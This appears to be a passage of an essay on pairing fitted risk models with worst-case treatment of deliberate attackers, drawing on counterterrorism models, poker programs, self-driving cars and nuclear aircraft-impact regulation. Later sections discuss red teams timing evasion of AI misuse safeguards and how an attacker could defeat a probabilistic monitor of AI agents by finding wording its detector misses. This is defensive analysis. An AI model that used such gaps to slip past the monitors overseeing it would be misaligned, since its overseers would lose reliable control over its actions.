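Boaz Golany and colleagues compared defences against chance with defences against strategy in their 2009 article *Nature plays with dice – terrorists do not*. A defender facing chance minimises the expected damage by spending money where it reduces that damage most. If she faces a strategist, she instead minimises the largest damage he could choose to do, which tends to spread the money more widely.

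The two ports illustrate this if the attacker can do no research, sees the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender spends everything on B, the attacker can expect to kill 60,000 people there or 300,000 at A, so he attacks A. If she splits the budget, he can expect to kill at most 120,000. A defender who wrongly believed that he cared only about whether the attack succeeded would spend everything on B and face five times as many deaths as she expected.

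In 2008, Cox recommended that defenders predict the attacker's best response to each defence and choose a defence accordingly. Defender-attacker-defender models, which Parnell and others have used, add a last move in which the defender limits the damage. Rios and Rios Insua describe in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* how these models are solved backwards. Analysts first find the best recovery from each possible attack, then the attack the attacker would prefer given that recovery, and finally the defence that leaves the defender best off.

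The defender's last move, after the attack, can change where she should spend her money. Suppose a power company can harden one of two substations. Losing the first cuts off 100,000 homes, but engineers can reroute power to all but 20,000 of them. Losing the second cuts off 60,000 homes, and engineers can reroute power to only 10,000. If the company ignores rerouting, it will harden the first substation, and an attack on the second could leave 50,000 homes without power. If it takes rerouting into account, it will harden the second, and an attack on the first could leave only 20,000 without power.

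What the defender needs to know depends on the version of the model. Gerald Brown and colleagues developed a version in which the attacker tries to do as much damage as possible, by the defender's own measure, so she needs to know what he can do but not what he wants. If he wants something else, she may spend money on stopping an attack he would never have made, but no single attack will do more damage than the predicted maximum. The prediction fails if he can do more than she assumed, such as destroying both substations at once.

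Decision trees can instead include the attacker's aims, as Parnell's do. This allows more precise predictions, but they are wrong if the defender misjudges those aims. The usual game-theoretic solution goes further and assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to hide them.

### Deriving a probability from the attacker's decision

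In adversarial risk analysis, the method Rios and Rios Insua propose, the defender can be uncertain about the attacker's aims and about how likely he thinks he is to succeed. She imagines thousands of attackers who differ in these ways, calculates what each would do, and uses the share who would attack as her probability of an attack.

In their example, the defender is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. She thinks a hijacking attempt would succeed 10 per cent of the time with marshals and 80 per cent without them. She thinks the terrorist belongs to one of two classes, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The first class values a successful hijacking at 50 to 100 points, a failed one at 0, and not trying at 0 to 50, with values near 0 the most likely.

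A terrorist must also guess whether there will be marshals on board, which depends on what he thinks the defender expects him to do. The defender could continue this chain of guesses indefinitely. Rios and Rios Insua end it where she has no more information and treat every value of the next belief as equally likely. If the recommendation depends on where or how the chain ends, she needs more intelligence before relying on it.

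In 10,000 simulations for each class, the attacker attempted a hijacking 84 per cent of the time in the first class and 39 per cent in the second, a weighted average of 75 per cent. On the defender's scale, where 100 means no marshals and no hijacking, using marshals scores 74 and doing without them scores 46.

The recommendation holds even if the estimates contain large errors, because marshals remain the better choice as long as the probability of an attempt is above 31 per cent. The figure of 75 per cent is much more sensitive to error. A terrorist with the average values would try whenever he thought his chance of success was above about 20 per cent, because a failed attempt is only slightly worse for him than not trying. If a group would lose its best people in a failed attempt, many fewer might try.

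Another of their examples depends more on the attacker's beliefs. A defender has protected two sites equally, but thinks the attacker probably overestimates the protection at site 1. He will see any resources she moves, then attack the site he thinks is weaker. Her chance of stopping an attack on a site equals the share of her resources there. Under the model's recommended allocation, she moves 15 per cent of her total resources from site 1 to site 2, leaving 35 per cent at site 1 and 65 per cent at site 2. The model predicts a 94 per cent probability that he will then attack site 2, so she can expect to stop him about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if she moved nothing.

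If an insider has told the attacker the true figures, he will attack site 1, and the defender will stop him only 35 per cent of the time. Equal protection would have stopped him half the time whatever he knew. Compared with equal protection, using the calculated probability raises her chance of stopping him by 13 percentage points if her model of his beliefs is right and lowers it by 15 if he knows the true figures.

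The method also assumes that the attacker chooses whatever he values most. Rios and Rios Insua defend this with research suggesting that terrorists use their limited resources where they expect to do significant damage with a high chance of success. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema had instead made the probability of each attack proportional to its value to the attacker, so an attack worth twice as much would be twice as likely. Rios and Rios Insua correctly object that an ideal attacker would always choose the more valuable attack, but the proportional rule leaves some probability on attacks that an attacker might choose by mistake or for reasons the defender hasn't guessed.

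### Estimating the risk from malicious uses of AI

Researchers have recently applied similar methods to people who use AI to do harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of malicious actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. This is close to the formula that Brown and Cox criticised, with the threat split into actors and attempts. Experts estimate these factors for an imaginary AI system that can solve benchmark tasks only up to a certain difficulty, and a simulation combines the ranges they give.

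Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the method on nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. When nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, they disagreed much more about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about success rates, so they agreed least about some of the things that attackers decide for themselves.

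The team tested their review process by sending one expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He disputed all three, which suggests he read them carefully but doesn't show that his own estimates would predict what attackers do.

The method does allow for some adaptation, because experts can say that a more capable AI system would attract more attackers. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the number of actors and the probability of success, although a higher chance of success would probably tempt more people to try. Suppose there are either 50 or 150 attackers, each making one attempt, and their success rate is either 5 or 15 per cent, with even odds in both cases. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 if the two are independent, but 12.5 if the larger number of attackers always comes with the higher success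 rate.

Attackers who change targets are also a problem, because each scenario fixes the kind of attacker, the target and the method. If banks improved their defences and halved the success rate of attacks on them, the estimated loss in the bank scenario would halve. Some of the criminals might turn to hospitals instead, but the estimate for hospitals would not change unless someone revised the number of actors in that scenario. This matters because Murray and colleagues want defenders to use the models to decide where to spend money. They also say that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that have been common in the past. They think this may be justified over the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk.

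*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) measures more directly how people respond to a defence. Red teams, who test a system by attacking it, try to get an AI assistant to answer dangerous requests, and their results show how long it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts estimate how long people would spend trying to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and how likely they would be to succeed in that time. In this calculation, safeguards reduce the risk by taking up time that attackers would otherwise spend on the pathogen.

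The estimate covers attackers who look for ways around the safeguards, since the red teams do that too. But it assumes that novices would make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly. Someone who adapted could drop the requests that the safeguards block most reliably and look for those answers elsewhere.

Work from 2026 pays more attention to adaptation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that frameworks for evaluating AI have begun to include reasoning about adversaries, but not yet systematically. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) goes much further with a mathematical framework for AI agents in finance. It treats quantities that a risk model would usually leave to chance as the choices of an attacker, who decides what to target, by which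 route and when. The attacker may have any of several sets of aims and costs, including one in which he simply wants to do as much harm as possible. The framework assumes that he knows how the system works, and measures the risk from whichever of the possible attackers' best responses does the most harm. Analysts still have to decide which attackers to include, and an attacker whose aims or costs they didn't consider could do more harm than they calculated.

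## Combining a fitted model with worst-case treatment

The makers of the motorway car know a lot about ordinary drivers and almost nothing about hostile ones. They can use the fitted model for ordinary drivers, assume the worst of everyone else, and combine the two in one calculation. Researchers at the University of Alberta worked out how to do this for poker, where a player may have studied an opponent's habits but can't be sure the opponent will keep to them.

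### Using a model without trusting it completely

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, imagine an opponent who follows the model with probability *w* and otherwise plays whatever hurts the player most. The player chooses the strategy σ that makes this sum as large as possible:

*w* × *u*(σ, model) + (1 − *w*) × min *u*(σ, τ)

Here *u* is the player's average winnings, and the minimum runs over every strategy τ the opponent could use. If *w* is 1, the player ignores the worst case and makes the best response to the model. If *w* is 0, the player ignores the model and adopts an equilibrium strategy, which does as well as possible against an opponent who knows it. Johanson and colleagues call the solutions restricted Nash responses. In their example, a rival has improved a program that the player has already studied. If the player expects the new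 version to play 75 per cent of hands like the old one, *w* is 0.75.

The worst-case opponent picks τ knowing σ, so the calculation already allows for a player whose strategy is public.

They tested the idea on two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. To model an opposing program, they typically recorded five million of its hands and counted how often it folded, called or raised in each kind of situation. For situations that never came up, the model simply assumed a call. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. These are their results for strategies designed to beat PsOpti4, an early program that played close to equilibrium:

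| Strategy | Against PsOpti4 | Against seven other programs | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of PsOpti4 | +137 | −231 to −85 | −129 |
| Restricted Nash response | +85 | −23 to +112 | +43 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | +36 | 0 to +123 | +56 |

The best response wins 137 from the program it was built for and loses to all the others. A well-prepared opponent can win more than 2,000 from one of those others, A60, yet every best response built for a different program loses to it.

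Small errors in the model also matter. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in computing time. The best response to S1239 won 106 from it, but the best response to S1399 won only 75 from S1239. With restricted responses, the drop was from 111 to 105.

None of these opponents was trying to exploit the player. To find how much a player could lose to one who was, Johanson and colleagues calculated the worst case in a simplified version of the game. Strategies close to the pure best response can lose thousands, far more than folding every hand. The researchers chose *w* for each restricted response so that its worst-case loss was about 100.

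They report that giving up a little against the model greatly reduces the worst-case loss, and their curves support this. But a limit as strict as 100 can require a larger sacrifice. Against PsOpti4 the player gave up 52 of the 137, and against A60 the winnings fell from 2,170 to 582. Against S1239 the limit did not reduce winnings.

The restricted response also won less on average than the near-equilibrium strategy, so it is the better choice only if the model has a fair chance of being right. If the other seven programs are equally likely, a player should prefer it once the chance of facing PsOpti4 is above about 31 per cent. The pure best response is worth playing only when that chance is above about 80 per cent.

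In a further test, a program learned during each match which of four prepared strategies worked best. Against two competition programs unrelated to the four, it did better than the near-equilibrium strategy when the four were restricted responses, and badly when they were best responses. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* later studied the same problem with incomplete data on the opponent. In 2015, Bowling and others announced that they had essentially solved this form of poker, so a program can now play it with almost no exploitable weakness. Winning more than such a program would from a predictable opponent still means taking some risk.

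### Two ways to follow a merging car

Suppose the makers of the motorway car can choose between two driving policies. The fast policy keeps the gap from the cut-in example, with a risk of about 5 in 10 million when an ordinary driver merges and one half when a hostile one does. The cautious policy keeps a longer gap and reduces these risks to 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100. The weight on the fitted model is now 1 − *s*, where *s* is the hostile share:

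risk per merge = (1 − *s*) × risk from an ordinary driver + *s* × risk from a hostile driver

For every ten million merges, the makers should expect this many serious collisions:

| Policy | Hostile share of one in a billion | Hostile share of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Cautious | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The cautious policy is safer in both columns, so the makers would choose the fast one only because waiting for a longer gap takes more time. Suppose they judge the delay over ten million merges to be as bad as six serious collisions. At a hostile share of one in a billion, the total harm is then equivalent to 5.0 serious collisions under the fast policy and 7.0 under the cautious one, so they choose the fast one. At one in a million the totals are 10.0 and 7.1, so they choose the cautious one. The choice changes at about one in 2.5 million, although the model of ordinary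 drivers stays the same.

In poker, a weight of 0.99 on the model already leaves some protection. In the driving case, a hostile driver is about a million times as dangerous as an ordinary one under the fast policy, so the makers would reach different decisions depending on whether they trusted the model 99.9999 per cent or 99.9999999 per cent.

Nobody can estimate the hostile share precisely from a record of ordinary traffic. The makers could instead set a limit on the worst case, such as requiring that a driver who tries to cause a crash succeeds at most one time in fifty, and choose the quickest policy that meets it. Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response is also the best choice under some limit on the worst case. If another strategy had an equally good worst case and won more against the model, its weighted sum of the two would be higher, and the player would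 have chosen it instead.

A limit on how often attacks succeed is easier for a regulator to work with than an estimate of the share of drivers who are hostile. Engineers can measure the success rate on a test track, and the public can debate what rate is acceptable. But any limit that involves a trade-off still implies a view of how many drivers are hostile, and regulators should be ready to state it.

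The formula also treats the hostile share as fixed, when it probably depends on the policy. A driver who wants insurance money needs two attempts on average to cause a crash with the fast car and a hundred with the cautious one. More people may target the fast car as its weakness becomes known. An estimate of the hostile share from the first years of service would then be too low for the fast car, and the comparison would make its policy look better than it is.

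Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to cover both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that nobody can put a number on. In their terms, the calculation replaces a single world model with a set. The set contains every mixture in which a share 1 − *s* of drivers follow the fitted model and the rest do anything. It covers both, provided somebody can justify the value of *s*.

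### Aircraft that crash and aircraft that someone aims

Nuclear regulators have used both treatments for the same physical event, an aircraft hitting a reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Aircraft Hazards* (2010) sets out how its staff should review the risk of accidental crashes. An applicant doesn't have to design the plant for them if the probability of a crash that releases radiation above the exposure guidelines is below the order of one in ten million a year. An estimate of around one in a million a year is also acceptable if a rigorous and realistic analysis indicates that the true figure is lower.

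Some sites pass on distance alone. A plant eight miles from an airport, for example, meets the airport criterion if the airport has fewer than 32,000 take-offs and landings a year, and there are similar criteria for military routes and airways. For a plant near an airway, the reviewers can use a formula:

crashes per year = crash rate per mile flown × flights per year × area of the plant ÷ width of the airway

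One rate used for commercial aircraft is 4 crashes per 10 billion miles. If 30,000 flights a year pass along a ten-mile-wide airway above a plant with an effective area of 0.02 square miles, the chance of a crash into the plant is about 2.4 in 100 million a year, which is low enough to pass.

The crash rate is based on flights whose pilots were trying to stay in the air, so the formula can't give the risk from a hijacker. The NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) therefore required the designers of new reactors to assess a deliberate impact separately. They must show, with little reliance on operator action, that the reactor core stays cooled or the containment stays intact, and that the spent fuel stays cooled or the pool holding it stays intact.

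The US federal rule *Aircraft impact assessment* (eCFR) requires reactor designers to assume a large commercial aircraft of the kind used for long-distance flights in the United States, with a typical fuel load. The assumed speed and angle of impact must reflect what both experienced and inexperienced pilots could manage at low altitude. The assessment excludes the probability of an attack, and the NRC wrote that its choice of aircraft and scenario "will not be linked to threat assessments".

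The rule applies worst-case treatment within narrow limits. Designers consider one type of impact and may use realistic instead of pessimistic analysis. The NRC classed the impact as "beyond-design-basis", so features that designers add only to meet the rule are exempt from its stricter requirements for ordinary safety equipment. However, the NRC replaced the proposed requirement to limit the effects "to the extent practicable" with fixed criteria that every new design must meet. It did not apply the rule to reactors already in operation, which since 2002 had needed plans for coping with large fires and explosions from any cause.

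Guards come under another regulation, the design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to defend itself against with high assurance. The NRC gave two reasons for leaving out attacks by aircraft. A private security force with legally available weapons could not reasonably be expected to stop an airliner, and such an attack resembles an act of war, which plant owners have no duty to defend against. In a press release, the NRC (2009) added that preventing the impact is the federal government's job.

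Neither reason depends on how likely the attack is. The NRC assigned each part of the problem to those who could act on it. The government tries to keep hijackers out of cockpits, designers make new buildings that can survive an impact, and plant operators plan for the fire.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) distinguishes most clearly between accidental and malicious crashes. Its guidance for inspectors, *External Hazards* (2024), lets a site exclude accidental crashes from its fault analysis if they would have no significant effect on safety or would happen less than once in ten million years. This threshold is similar to the American one but covers every crash on the site, whether or not it releases radiation. The guidance does not let a site exclude malicious crashes on grounds of frequency.

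The same document notes that, as an exception, the figures for accidental crashes conventionally include the 1988 terrorist bombing of an airliner over Scotland, whose wreckage fell on the town of Lockerbie. This makes sense when estimating the risk to a building on the ground, because the bomber chose the aircraft and not what lay beneath it. When an attack harms something the attacker did not target, a fitted frequency may describe that risk reasonably well.

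### A gap between two car standards

Carmakers also have separate standards for accidents and attacks, and neither covers a driver who brakes on purpose. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, for instance because the software misreads a scene. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the lane-keeping system seems to be working. Engineers look for situations that could trigger a hazard and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, partly based on how often those situations occur in traffic. The standard does not cover cybersecurity threats or deliberate abuse of the car's functions.

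Under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for car cybersecurity, engineers work out what an attacker could do to a car's electronics, how much damage would follow, and how feasible the attack is. They can judge feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity an attacker would need. Feasibility is a better measure than frequency for deliberate attacks, because engineers can assess it even if no one has tried the attack.

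On such a scale, braking fully after a merge would be among the easiest attacks, since it takes a few seconds, an ordinary car and no expertise. But the driver doesn't tamper with the electronics. The sensors measure his braking accurately and the software works as its makers intended. A company that follows both standards could therefore assess sudden braking under ISO 21448 using the rate at which ordinary drivers do it, while its security team has no reason to consider it.

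The driver who fakes a lane change is a little closer to the security standard because he gives the predictor misleading evidence, but he does so only by steering his own car.

Neither standard stops a company from doing more. An inexpensive improvement would be for the security team to rate how easily somebody could deliberately cause each dangerous traffic situation on the safety team's list. Situations that are rare in the data but easy to stage would then get worst-case treatment, and the company could keep using the fitted frequencies for the rest.

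### When the fitted model is not enough

A system needs worst-case treatment alongside its fitted model when the harm that hostile people could add in a year might rival the harm the model predicts. Five conditions make that likely:

- Someone gains from the harm.
- The action is cheap for the person who takes it.
- He or others can repeat it against many copies of the system.
- The harm comes before anyone can detect the attempt.
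- Nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the hostile share.

The motorway car meets all five. An insurance payment gives the driver a motive, and he takes on some risk and a damaged bumper by trying. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so a trick that works on one should work on the others. He brakes before the car can recognise him. One apparently deliberate crash among 78 reports gives no useful upper bound on how many others would try.

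Repeated attacks can quickly cause more collisions than the model predicts. The fleet in the cut-in example meets ten million merging cars a year and is expected to have five serious collisions with ordinary drivers. Ten people who each tried to cause a collision once a day, with a one in two chance of success, would cause five a day. If the makers needed a month to notice the pattern and lengthen the gap, there would be about 150 collisions in that time.

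A drunk driver doesn't meet the first condition. He may be just as dangerous in a single encounter, but he gains nothing from a crash and doesn't look for the car's weak points. The fitted model covers him if the data include enough drunk drivers.

An airliner aimed at a reactor meets the first condition but is far from easy to carry out. The September 11 attacks took a long period of preparation, and all nineteen hijackers died. Regulators paired the two treatments anyway, and the reason must be the size of the harm, since one success would be enough. Ease and repeatability are therefore not strictly necessary, but they matter for systems like cars, where each success does limited damage.

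The nuclear case also shows how hard it is to satisfy a regulator about the last condition. In the 25 years since September 2001, nobody has flown an airliner into any of the roughly 100 power reactors in the United States, which gives about 2,500 reactor-years without an attack. Even if attacks came at a steady rate, this record would only show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 800 per reactor per year. That limit is some 12,000 times the one-in-ten-million threshold used for accidents. If only one attack in a hundred caused a serious release, the limit on the rate of releases would still be about 120 times too high.

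The fourth condition is having time to react. The U-turn driver had to move sideways before he became a danger, so a car that reacts quickly could use ordinary predictions until he did. But when people block robotaxis on purpose, more worst-case caution would only help the blockers.

This last example suggests a sixth condition, that some available measure makes the worst case less bad. A car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbour from swerving into it. Counting that collision in the guarantee gives the passengers accurate information about the risk but doesn't change the driving policy. The NRC applied a similar test when it excused private guards from having to stop airliners and turned to the reactor's designers instead.

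### A worst case that leaves out the attacker

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that partly combines a fitted model with worst-case treatment. The monitor checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending a file to an outsider, and blocks it if the probability of breaking a security policy could be too high. The monitor relies on tools that sometimes fail, including software that detects private data.

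In one example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a detector gives one earlier message a 45 per cent chance of containing sensitive information and another a 25 per cent chance. A monitor that ignores anything below 50 per cent would disregard both. The chance that at least one is sensitive is 59 per cent if the two are independent, but it could be as high as 70 per cent, depending on how they are related. The researchers' method applies worst-case treatment to this unmeasured relationship by calculating an upper limit that holds for every possibility.

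They take the failure rates from tests. If a detector misses nothing in 1,000 test documents, the standard 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. They assume that the attacker knows the policy, the tools and these rates, but that the tools fail independently of what he does. This second assumption is wrong if he finds a wording that the detector misses, because he can use it every time, and the failure rate for his documents is then 100 per cent.

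Solko-Breslin and colleagues state this assumption and say it can be justified in two ways: either the tools receive only input that outsiders cannot influence, or developers have made the tools robust to the changes an attacker could make. They leave checking it to others. The first justification fails for an agent that reads email from strangers. The earlier results on Go suggest caution about the second, since KataGo's defences worked well against known attacks but lost to new ones.

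All five conditions hold for such an agent if it handles valuable data. A fuller pairing would keep the tested rate for a company's own documents and treat the detector as failing on anything an outsider could have written. The monitor would then block more legitimate actions. Solko-Breslin and colleagues accept the same drawback, on a smaller scale, when their upper limit is loose.

### What it costs to guard against everything

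One objection to worst-case treatment is that a system that always prepares for the worst is useless. A car that allows for every physically possible move by other road users may never leave the car park, and a monitor that distrusts every document will block most of an office's work. If engineers apply worst-case treatment wherever they can imagine an enemy, they give up everyday benefits for protection against attacks that may never come. More people may even die if automated cars are so slow and irritating that people choose to drive themselves.

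The objection holds against treating everything as worst case, but pairing a fitted model with worst-case treatment requires much less. The makers of the motorway car would have to allow for full braking by a driver who has just merged. They wouldn't have to allow for a driver who steers into a concrete barrier, unless someone showed that a driver could gain from this and lose little by it. The poker results also suggest that the first steps away from a pure best response sacrifice the least performance, though nobody has shown that the same holds for driving. Where the policies that suit ordinary drivers already handle the worst case, pairing requires only the extra analysis.

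The NRC is now reconsidering its judgement of how much cost is too much. *The Sunset Rule* (NRC, 2026) sets the aircraft-impact requirement to expire on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it, following an executive order to attach expiry dates to regulations. The NRC admits that some new plants would then no longer have to consider a deliberate impact at the design stage. It also points out that the requirement always went beyond what it considers adequate protection, and that operators would still have to plan for large fires and explosions, including those an aircraft might cause.

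It argues in part that locked cockpit doors and better airport security have made such an attack significantly less likely. This is surely true of hijackings like those of 2001. But the 2009 assessment did not depend on how likely an attack was, and a lower likelihood is a reason to drop the assessment only if someone can say how low it is. That figure can't be worked out from the record of the past 25 years.

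The cost argument is stronger. In 2009 the NRC had large reactors in mind. Their heavy containment buildings already protected them well, so designers mainly had to pay for the analysis. Many companies now want to build small reactors without such buildings, and protecting these against an airliner would cost much more. The NRC thinks their smaller size and safer design would at least partly make up for the lost protection. If so, designers may be able to show that an impact would release little radiation, and the NRC could keep the assessment but remove much of the expense by rewriting the criteria to accept that as proof.

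Six of the 15 public submissions raised objections serious enough for the NRC to answer, and two of the six came from state agencies. Critics said the remaining rules deal with the response after an impact and don't replace protection built into the design. The NRC has promised a full analysis of costs and benefits, with public comment, before it removes the requirement.

The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) also proposes wider changes to nuclear security rules to make them more efficient. Its press release describes a framework "designed to address credible risks". The campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that plants would become more vulnerable to attack. In reviews of accidents, a "credible" event is one likely enough to need guarding against. If regulators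 used the word in the same sense for attackers, they would rule out attacks they judged too infrequent, which the UK guidance forbids for malicious crashes.

Even a well-chosen worst case has limits, and an attacker who knows them can try to act outside them. The UK therefore classifies its definition of the malicious aircraft threat. Carmakers can't keep their limits secret for long, because anyone can watch how much room a car leaves. They can still state which attacks the guarantee covers, so that passengers, police and insurers know which ones they have to deal with themselves.
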